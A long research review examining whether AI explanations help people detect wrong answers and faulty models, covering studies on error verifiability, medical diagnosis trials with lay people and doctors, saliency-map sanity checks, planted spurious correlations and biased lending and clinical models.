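Fok and Weld's idea needs a measurement that separates the effect of an explanation from the reader's own ability. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose one, which they call error verifiability. Judges first decide whether an AI system's answer is right without seeing its explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups:

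- wrong answers accepted as right
- wrong answers recognized as wrong
- right answers rejected as wrong
- right answers recognized as right

Judges who have the explanation then assess the same answers. The score is the average of their accuracy in the four groups, with each group counting equally:

verifiability = (accuracy in group 1 + group 2 + group 3 + group 4) ÷ 4

A judge who accepts everything gets 0% in the first two groups and 100% in the other two, for a score of 0.5. This is the same score as flipping a coin, however often the AI system is right. An ordinary average would give this judge 95% if the system was right 95% of the time.

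Zhu and colleagues mostly used language models as judges, after finding moderate agreement between the models and 19 students on competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference is only about four judgments out of 152 and may be due to chance, but the explanations clearly did not help much.

Zhu and colleagues also found that training raised one small model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by as much as 56 percentage points but barely changed its verifiability score. One stage of training teaches a model to produce responses that people prefer. Just before this stage, judges with the explanation caught 71.7% of the wrong answers that had gone unnoticed without it. Afterward, they caught 60.2%. The researchers suggest that this stage makes explanations of wrong answers more fluent, which removes signs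 of error.

More accurate models also tended to have lower verifiability scores on all five sets of questions. If this holds for human readers, a better model would make fewer mistakes, but they would be harder to catch. A lender that upgraded its model could not assume that its officers would still catch enough of the mistakes.

Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style did not reliably help. On the grade-school problems, simplifying the language lowered the score for all three models tested. Two other methods worked, and both added information from outside the original explanation:

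- For mathematics, a model compared the explanation with several other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08.
- For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked any that were false or impossible to verify. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

These gains are modest, and the second method needs a more reliable fact-checker. But they support the view that an explanation must contain something the reader can use as a check, and that better presentation is not enough. The evidence would be stronger if it came from people making decisions about other people, where the right answer is rarely as clear as in mathematics.

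### Making people decide first

Institutions can also change how people use the explanation, for example by requiring reviewers to make a decision before seeing the model's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this kind of measure, which they called cognitive forcing, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that it reduced overreliance but took more effort.

People can catch more mistakes without getting better at judging advice. According to Zhu and colleagues, interventions of this kind reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. People become more willing to reject advice, even when it is right. In the used-car experiment, by contrast, explanations made people more willing to accept advice.

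Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how costly each mistake is. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and deciding first raises rejection of wrong advice by 10 percentage points, but lowers acceptance of right advice by 5. Accuracy changes by:

0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 5 = −1.25 percentage points

A company that looked only at accuracy would abandon the measure. But if accepting a wrong recommendation does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the first term doubles and the result becomes a gain of 1.25. People may weigh these harms differently. A lender may care most about wrong recommendations to approve, because it loses money when the borrower defaults, while an applicant cares about wrong recommendations to refuse.

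Another approach is to tell people how uncertain the model is, so that they know when to check. Park and colleagues tested a simple version of this by changing the wording of the reasoning chains. People reported errors in 50% of chains written in a cautious tone, 47% in a neutral tone and 41% in a confident tone. Tone had no clear effect on their trust or their agreement with the verdict.

A cautious tone helps most if the model uses it when its answer is likely to be wrong. Zhu and colleagues reworded explanations to sound uncertain only where a model had low confidence in its answer. This was no better than making every explanation sound uncertain, because the model's confidence was a poor predictor of its errors.

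Explanations that use numbers or charts can also fail. In a study by Rollwagen and colleagues, hospital staff saw forecasts of how much care patients would need, with a shaded band that was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. When asked to name the days with the most certain forecasts, they were right about only 41% of the days they named, on average. The band also lowered their confidence in their decisions, from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. If people misread a warning like this, it may make them hesitate on the wrong days.

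The fact-checker's confidence was more useful when Jain and colleagues used it to decide which cases people should handle. Sending the 280 least certain sentences to people working without assistance raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. This worked because the fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and people were more accurate than the fact-checker on those sentences. A lender could similarly send uncertain applications to loan officers, who would see the evidence but not the model's recommendation. The lender would first have to confirm that its officers were more accurate than the model on those applications, which is difficult without repayment records for the people it refused.

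As participants in the Google DeepMind study gained practice, their own judgments improved and the evidence no longer helped them. The forms of assistance that pushed them toward a verdict became harmful. A lender that tested its explanations only on new loan officers could therefore miss when the explanations began to do more harm than good.

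## What trials with doctors and patients found

Two large medical experiments published in 2026 tested how AI explanations affect people making a diagnosis, and their authors drew opposite conclusions. In one, written explanations helped lay people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. In the other, radiologists made more correct diagnoses after reading a model's step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers concluded had helped them catch the model's errors. The figures support the warning about lay people better than the claim about radiologists.

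### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

Each person judged 12 images, and the AI's diagnosis was right for 10 of them. Everyone saw this diagnosis and the model's confidence in it. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw a heat map of the regions that had contributed most to the diagnosis, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation. Some participants judged each image before seeing the AI's help, and the table shows how much their accuracy changed afterward, in percentage points.

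| Form of help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same results for the published version, rounded to 13 and 21.

Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they raised participants' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Either difference alone could be due to chance. But written explanations also made accuracy depend more on whether the AI was right, widening the gap between the two cases by 11.3 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

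Across all forms of AI help, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Participants would have reached 83.3% by copying every AI diagnosis. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, with accuracy on ordinary moles rising by 11 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which could easily be chance.

GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, produced the written explanations. The researchers gave it each photograph and a separate model's diagnosis, and told it to explain the reason for that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the other model's calculation, so its text could match what the diagnosis depended on only by coincidence. The heat maps came from the diagnosing model but influenced people less.

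In one case, the model mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma. The explanation given was that one half of the mole did not match the other, a standard warning sign. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented features but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. They also acknowledge that they may have made GPT-4V sound more confident by telling it to list only reasons it was certain of.

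Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, poor written explanations helped lay people about 9 to 12 points more than poor heat maps or similar images did. According to Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. They were also more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had written the explanation.

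### The break-even point

Whether written explanations raise lay people's average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of its diagnoses that are right, adding an explanation to the diagnosis changes accuracy by:

p × 4.8 − (1 − p) × 6.5 percentage points

This is zero when p is 6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%. When p is higher, explanations raise average accuracy even though they make people respond worse to the AI's errors.

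In this experiment the AI was right 83.3% of the time. Over 1,200 judgments, explanations would add 48 correct answers where the AI was right and remove 13 where it was wrong, a net gain of 35, or 2.9 percentage points. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that wrong advice hurt people more than right advice helped them, and that the team had simply been able to train very good models.

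The 58% figure is rough because it is calculated from two uncertain differences. The calculation also assumes that people would respond in the same way to a less accurate AI, although they might learn to distrust one. The figure compares explanations only with a bare diagnosis. By the same method, a diagnosis with a written explanation is better than no AI help only if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. If the AI is right between 58% and 61% of the time, explanations would improve on the bare diagnosis, but people would do better without the AI.

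The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. At the accuracy in this experiment, explanations would do more harm than good if each correct answer lost to wrong advice mattered more than 3.7 times as much as each one gained from right advice (48 ÷ 13). That could be the case in medicine, where missing a melanoma can be far worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

The large fall in accuracy after wrong advice could have happened even if people followed right advice more readily. People were right about 70% of the time on their own, so right advice could correct only the remaining 30% or so, while wrong advice could mislead everyone who had started with the right answer. If 70% of people had initially been right in both situations, right advice would have changed the minds of about 45% of those who disagreed with it, and wrong advice only about 30%. The true shares could differ,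 because the images the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people.

### Physicians with little to lose

The same study gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images, and the text box suggested matching names from a list of 445 skin diseases. The researchers focused on four conditions, including Lyme disease and a form of skin lymphoma, and mixed them with 30 others. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

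Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. The AI's diagnosis alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, heat maps by 21.6, similar images by 21.0 and written explanations by 17.7. Written explanations helped physicians least, although the differences could be due to chance.

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever form of help they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors because they could check its diagnoses against their own knowledge, and Columbia DBMI calls expertise a "firewall". But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. A better measure of resistance would be how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong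 diagnosis.

The physicians also seem to have resisted a lot of good advice. Even with AI help, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time, while copying the AI would have made it right nearly 80% of the time. They included the right diagnosis among their three answers about 60% of the time, up from 16%, so many may have added the AI's suggestion below their own. This caution doesn't show that they could tell when the AI was wrong.

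To separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if their answers were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

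These results are consistent with expertise protecting people from bad advice, but the measure does not separate deference from ignorance. Someone who ignored the AI completely but did not know the answers to the two or three cases it got wrong would count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate on their own (65.8% compared with 72.5%), because weaker participants were more likely to misjudge both cases the AI got wrong, whether or not they followed its advice.

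Written explanations had one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 for physicians without AI help. This could matter in practice because a physician who knows that a diagnosis is doubtful can refer the patient to a specialist. For lay people, written explanations of wrong diagnoses made confidence match accuracy less closely.

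### Seeing the advice first

Some participants first judged the images alone. The others saw the AI's help from the start and then reviewed their answers with the help hidden, so everyone made two decisions about each image.

Judging first made almost no difference to final accuracy. Lay participants who did so were 0.5 points more accurate and physicians who did so were 2.0 points less accurate, but both differences could be due to chance.

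Seeing the advice first seemed to make people more deferential. The share of deferential people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average among lay people, and 19.0 points higher among physicians when they saw written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in the physicians' firewall, and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. But in the preprint's adjusted analysis, the effect could be due to chance in both groups. The measure of deference also has the flaw described above.

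Making people decide first is still a reasonable precaution, since earlier research on cognitive forcing found that it reduced overreliance. But it did not protect the lay people in this study. The 21.1-point fall occurred among participants who gave their own answer first and then changed it.

The radiology researchers suggest the opposite order. They cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterward. Both recommendations could be right, since early advice may bring up a diagnosis the physician would have missed but may also discourage independent thought.

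### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 US radiologists who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist typed in diagnoses for the same 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case included a short patient history and one or two scans.

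One group worked without AI. GPT-4 gave a second group a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third group a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, and a fourth group a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists shown the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown a plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Compared with no AI, accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the plain diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with the list, but both gains could be due to chance.

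The evidence that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists more than a plain diagnosis is fairly weak. These two groups had only 23 or 24 radiologists each. When the researchers adjusted for experience, computer skills and other differences between the radiologists, the advantage was no longer significant at the 5% level. The step-by-step advice was also longer, averaging 189 words compared with 63. Adjusting for length and the time radiologists took reduced the advantage to 2.5 points.

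### Where the radiologists' gain came from

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, when both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with plain advice. Radiologists who saw the reasoning therefore followed wrong advice about as often as those who didn't, which counts against the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helped them "identify and correct potential errors" in the model's diagnoses.

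Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses and raised its overall accuracy to 80%, from 75% in the plain format. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning therefore got more accurate advice as well as a longer explanation.

The published percentages and group sizes make it possible to work out where the 7.2 points came from.

| | Plain diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
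|---|---|---|
| Model's diagnoses that were right | 75% | 80% |
| Right diagnoses followed | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 28.3% | 30.4% |
| Right diagnoses followed, as a share of all cases | 66.7% | 73.9% |

The figure for wrong plain diagnoses is lower here than in the earlier comparison because it includes two cases in which the explanation was right but the diagnosis was wrong.

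The 7.2-point difference in the last row accounts for the whole advantage, so the advantage arose entirely in cases where the model was right. About 4.4 points came from the model being right more often, and about 2.8 from radiologists following its right diagnoses more often. If radiologists had been better at catching the model's errors, some of the advantage would have come from cases where it was wrong.

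"Followed" means only that the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as the model. Some radiologists would have reached that diagnosis anyway, so these figures probably overstate the model's influence. But this problem affects both formats, and the claim about catching errors still lacks support.

In one of two analyses meant to account for the model's accuracy, the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were still about 1.65 times those with plain advice (coefficient 0.504, P = 0.016). This is evidence that the format itself helped, but it does not show how. Step-by-step reasoning may have made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice. The model was also wrong in only four or five cases per format, so any adjustment for its errors depends on very few cases.

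In the other analysis, they kept only the cases in which the model's correctness was the same in every format. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with plain advice, and the difference was not significant. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this excludes the cases in which the model's help made the most difference. The percentages are consistent with only eight cases, and the model apparently got all of them right, so this analysis could not have shown whether the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors.

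### Lists of possible diagnoses

Doctors routinely make a list of possible diagnoses, called a differential diagnosis, to avoid settling on one too early. In the radiology study, getting such a list from an AI, rather than a single answer, seemed to have the opposite effect. Radiologists followed the advice 80.0% of the time when the list's main diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, and 63.3% of the time when only the diagnosis was wrong.

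These figures may exaggerate the effect. Spitzer and colleagues say they counted agreement with the first diagnosis on the list, but the percentages fit a count of agreement with any of the five. If so, comparing them with the 30% for a single diagnosis is unfair, because a radiologist is much more likely to match one of five diagnoses than one in particular.

A list could still mislead by seeming complete. One patient had a mass in an eye that had been blind for several years, along with signs of cancer in her liver and spine. The correct diagnosis was a melanoma that had started in the eye. GPT-4's list contained metastatic carcinoma, three other disorders of the eye socket and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, but no melanoma. A radiologist who chose only from these five would have been wrong. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on a similar effect, in which people shown a branching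 diagram of possible causes overlooked the ones it left out. The step-by-step version identified melanoma of the eye in this case.

### What could reconcile the two studies

The table shows how accuracy changed when people received a written explanation instead of a diagnosis alone. For the radiologists, the explanation was the step-by-step reasoning.

| | Lay people | Primary care physicians | Radiologists |
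|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Melanoma or mole | Name the skin disease | Diagnose from history and scans |
| Change in overall accuracy | +2.9 | −8.1 | +7.2 |
| Could easily be chance? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Response to wrong advice | Probably worse | No clear change | No clear change |

The results for the two groups of doctors conflict less than they seem to, because a small benefit would be consistent with both. The 95% interval for the primary care physicians runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, and the interval for the radiologists starts at a gain of 0.3.

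Expertise is the most natural explanation for the difference between lay people and radiologists. A radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with years of similar scans, while a lay person told that a mole has an irregular border may start to see one. Research on specialists gives this some support. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found that 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate when an AI explained its predictions. However, 20 of them became less accurate, and the overall figure combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses, but this does not show that they became better at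 noticing the AI's mistakes.

Expertise does not always protect people, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge: other studies have found medical experts misled by AI. It's also hard to say which group loan officers resemble. They have experience but get little feedback on the loans they refuse, so they may have had less chance to learn when a plausible reason is wrong.

Radiologists could check whether the reasoning matched the patient's history and scans and whether the steps supported the conclusion, while the lay people had only a photograph and a brief lesson on the warning signs of melanoma. In the radiology study, the same model also produced the reasoning and the diagnosis together, so the reasoning could improve the diagnosis. In the dermatology study, GPT-4V had to justify a diagnosis that another model had already made, whether or not it was right.

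The accuracy of the advice probably matters more than how it is explained. Lutton (2026) reports a trial in which people tried to name skin conditions from photographs. They were right 7.9% of the time with ordinary web searches, 22.8% with an AI's predictions, and 36.2% when panels of dermatologists secretly supplied the suggestions. The last increase, 13.4 points, is far larger than the 2.9 points that written explanations added for lay people in the dermatology study.

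Both main studies used 2024 versions of GPT-4, and newer models may give better advice. Better advice would make explanations look more useful on average, because the AI would be further above the break-even point, but it would not necessarily make people better at noticing the remaining errors.

People saw few of those errors in either experiment. The AI was wrong in two of each lay person's 12 cases, and in four or five of the radiologists' 20 when it gave a single diagnosis. A better test would include many more wrong diagnoses. It would give people with different levels of expertise the same cases and the same AI diagnoses, and change only the explanation. Researchers could then count how often each group switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

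## Whether explanations expose a faulty model

A loan officer who catches a wrong recommendation helps one applicant, but finding a fault in the model that caused the error would help everyone the model assesses. The model might rely on a protected trait, such as sex, or on a spurious feature, which predicts the outcome in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the computer scientist Jenna Wiens gives the example of medical records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those records could learn to treat being female as a sign of lower risk, and would then repeatedly miss the disease in women.

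Ordinary accuracy tests often fail to reveal such a fault. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. The heart failure model would score well because many of its missed cases would count as correct when checked against the records.

An explanation could avoid this problem because it describes what an output depended on, whether or not the output is correct according to the records. If "sex" appeared near the top of the list of factors, a few cases might be enough to expose a fault that affects thousands of patients. This is the strongest claim made for explanations, and regulators have relied on it. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can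 review the reasoning.

### Explanations that ignore the model

An explanation can expose a faulty model only if it would look different for a sound one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether this holds for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model. They replaced the learned weights in trained image models with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroys what a model has learned, so its maps should change.

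Some methods passed the first test, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, however much of the model the researchers scrambled. In a second test, they trained models on images with shuffled labels, which the models could only memorize. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the model had not learned to recognize digits. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

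Later work has weakened these results. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the failures came from the choice of images. If a picture contains only one object, an explanation method may highlight it for both a trained model and a scrambled one. They put two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a model to name only the object from one group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained model and both objects for an untrained one, so it responded to what the model had learned.

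Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that pure noise does very well on the scrambling test, because a random map never resembles the previous one. Scrambling the last layers also leaves the earlier ones intact, so an accurate map should keep some of its shape. When they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the model's prediction, Guided Backpropagation beat several methods that had done better on the scrambling test.

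Both replies accept that a useful explanation must depend on the model. But the scrambling test is a poor way to rank methods, and the 2018 results are no longer a good reason to reject Guided Backpropagation.

### Models with planted faults

An explanation that depends on the model may still fail to reveal a fault that nobody suspects. To test this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models with planted faults. The models estimated children's stage of development from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. In each case, the researchers added a signal, such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, the signal marked children who had not reached puberty, so a model could learn to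 rely on the tag rather than the bones.

The researchers then checked whether each model had learned the shortcut. They took images the model had placed in other classes, added the signal and counted how many switched to the marked class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attributions took the form of saliency maps.
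- Concept activation measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses and illustrates with examples, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag".
- Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an output.

For feature attributions, the similarity score measures how alike two maps look. A score of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, and a score above 0.75 means high similarity. The table gives results for two attribution methods on the hand X-rays with the hospital tag.

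| Maps compared | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The first row is encouraging because the maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. But in the second row, they also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, so a developer could easily wrongly conclude that the model relied on it. In the third row, the developer has only untagged images. The faulty model's Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like a normal model's. Its Gradient maps differed more, but they could not highlight a tag that was not in the image, and a developer would not usually have a normal model for comparison.

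Attributions did much worse with the blurred background. The first-row scores fell to 0.21 and 0.13, so the maps barely indicated the blur even on images that contained it.

Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised no false alarms, but it missed the blur. Scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal that anything was wrong, so a developer would have to think of testing for a hospital tag. Training point ranking worked only if the developer started from an image that contained the signal. A common measure of its quality, the share of top-ranked training images from the correct class, improved for faulty models.

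### Telling people what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median answer, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
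|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and concept activation rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible fault that someone already suspects, but do not reliably reveal an unknown one.

People who got no warning did slightly better than this suggests. When shown feature attribution or concept activation, they rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one, while people without explanations rated both the same. But their rating of the faulty model was 3, which is neutral, and a hospital might well use a model with a neutral rating.

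### Bias that readers overlook

A lender's model is more likely to discriminate through a proxy than by using sex directly. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) compared the two by asking people to predict whether borrowers on a lending website would repay on time, with advice from a deliberately biased model. One version of the model penalized women directly. The other penalized applicants who had attended women's colleges, and participants saw the applicant's university but not their sex.

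Feature attributions helped people notice the bias when the chart listed gender, but not when it listed university, a proxy for gender. In both cases, the attributions made people more likely to accept the biased predictions. In the proxy case, telling people that the model's results favored men and which universities were associated with women helped them recognize the unfairness more often and led them to predict repayment for more women. That information came from comparing the model's results by group, which does not require explaining any single prediction.

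A selective explanation can hide even direct discrimination. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model whose only rule was that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. They showed each of 83 people eight candidates and the model's predictions for them. Some participants also saw accurate but irrelevant details, such as charts of the candidate's grades and the real results of similar candidates.

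People given all these details agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Of the 28 people who saw only the candidates' profiles and the predictions, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either group that got extra information. Nobody worked out the rule, and the researchers had deliberately left out any attribution that would have revealed it. The experiment therefore shows what a company could hide but doesn't test how well an honest attribution would work.

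One of the details was the model's accuracy, which was 93.7%. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been more accurate, at 94.8%.

### Clinicians with biased models

Clinicians might be better at spotting a fault, since they know which parts of a scan matter. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

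According to the University of Michigan, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| Help from AI | Accuracy | Change from no AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
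| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

Heat maps reduced the harm from biased models by 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study does not rule out a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point reduction would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

These heat maps pointed to the bones, where the model had found its evidence, so they were not misleading in the way a false reason in a refusal letter would be. But a heat map shows which region affected the model's output, not how the model used that region, so clinicians had to work out that highlighted bones meant the model was estimating age. Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern.

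Some defenders of explanations accept this limit. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that even if explanations cannot reliably reveal spurious features, they can help with individual diagnoses. It cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with saliency maps than with the AI's output alone. But a hospital could gain that benefit from a faulty model and still not know that the model was faulty.

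General warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples for invented diseases with help from a biased AI. The experiments found that warnings can make people less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

### Clear models and large mistakes

An interpretable model might make a fault easier to see, because readers can see the calculation itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), through four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw how the model had calculated them.

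The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than one of the same size with a single bathroom. In the first experiment, people who could see the calculation corrected this inflated price less than people who saw only the prediction. The second experiment produced the same result with prices closer to the US average.

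In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the calculation no longer made a difference. In the fourth, the researchers told some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and seeing the calculation again did no reliable harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment.

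The researchers did see the clear model's fault. They chose the three-bathroom apartment after seeing how much the model added per bathroom. But they were studying the model, while the participants were trying to price apartments. A lender might therefore learn more by giving an interpretable model to an auditor than by showing the model's calculation to every loan officer.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked people directly where a model was weak. They trained an interpretable model on too little data, so that it made implausible predictions, such as higher demand for rental bikes in strong winds. The 42 participants knew the model was imperfect. They saw charts of how each input affected its predictions, practiced on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and got feedback after each one. Some could ask a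 chatbot about the charts, and the rest had a fixed set of questions and answers.

Afterward, they had to choose which of six ranges of an input contained a large error. They were right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. If they knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then:

k + (1 − k) ÷ 6 = 0.33, so k is about 0.20

Participants could identify about one weak spot in five. The chatbot made no clear difference, as people who had it scored 34% and those who did not scored 31%.

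Participants predicted the number of rentals better than the model did, with an average error of 99 rentals compared with the model's 121. But they may have relied on common sense about cycling. Everyone had charts, feedback and some form of assistance, so the experiment cannot show which of these helped.

### Faults that explanations did reveal

Adebayo and colleagues cite the best-known success, in which LIME showed that an image model was identifying wolves by the snow in the background. They also cite research in which explanations helped reveal that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on shortcuts. Both faults were visible, and a person who saw the explanation could tell at once that the highlighted feature was irrelevant.

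Explanations can also expose faults in audio models. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to the training recordings for a model that recognized emotions. The explanations located the coughs with a score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They also gave a cough some weight in a model trained on the original recordings. The researchers think the cough did affect that model slightly, because its training recordings probably contained very few coughs.

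Looking for patterns across many explanations may reduce the need to know the fault in advance. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the sounds that explained a model's decisions, had AI models describe them and used a language model to find recurring themes. One theme showed that a model was using laughter to detect applause. A person still has to decide whether a theme is a fault.

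This approach works only if the software can isolate and describe the feature. Adebayo and colleagues examined an earlier method that finds concepts by dividing images into segments. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

### Testing the model directly

Adebayo and colleagues established that their models were faulty by adding the tag to images and counting how many predictions changed, not by using an explanation. Anyone who suspects that a model relies on a tag can do the same, and the count is easier to interpret than a map, which may highlight the tag even in a sound model. Explanations therefore work best when someone already suspects the fault, but a direct test is then possible and usually more reliable.

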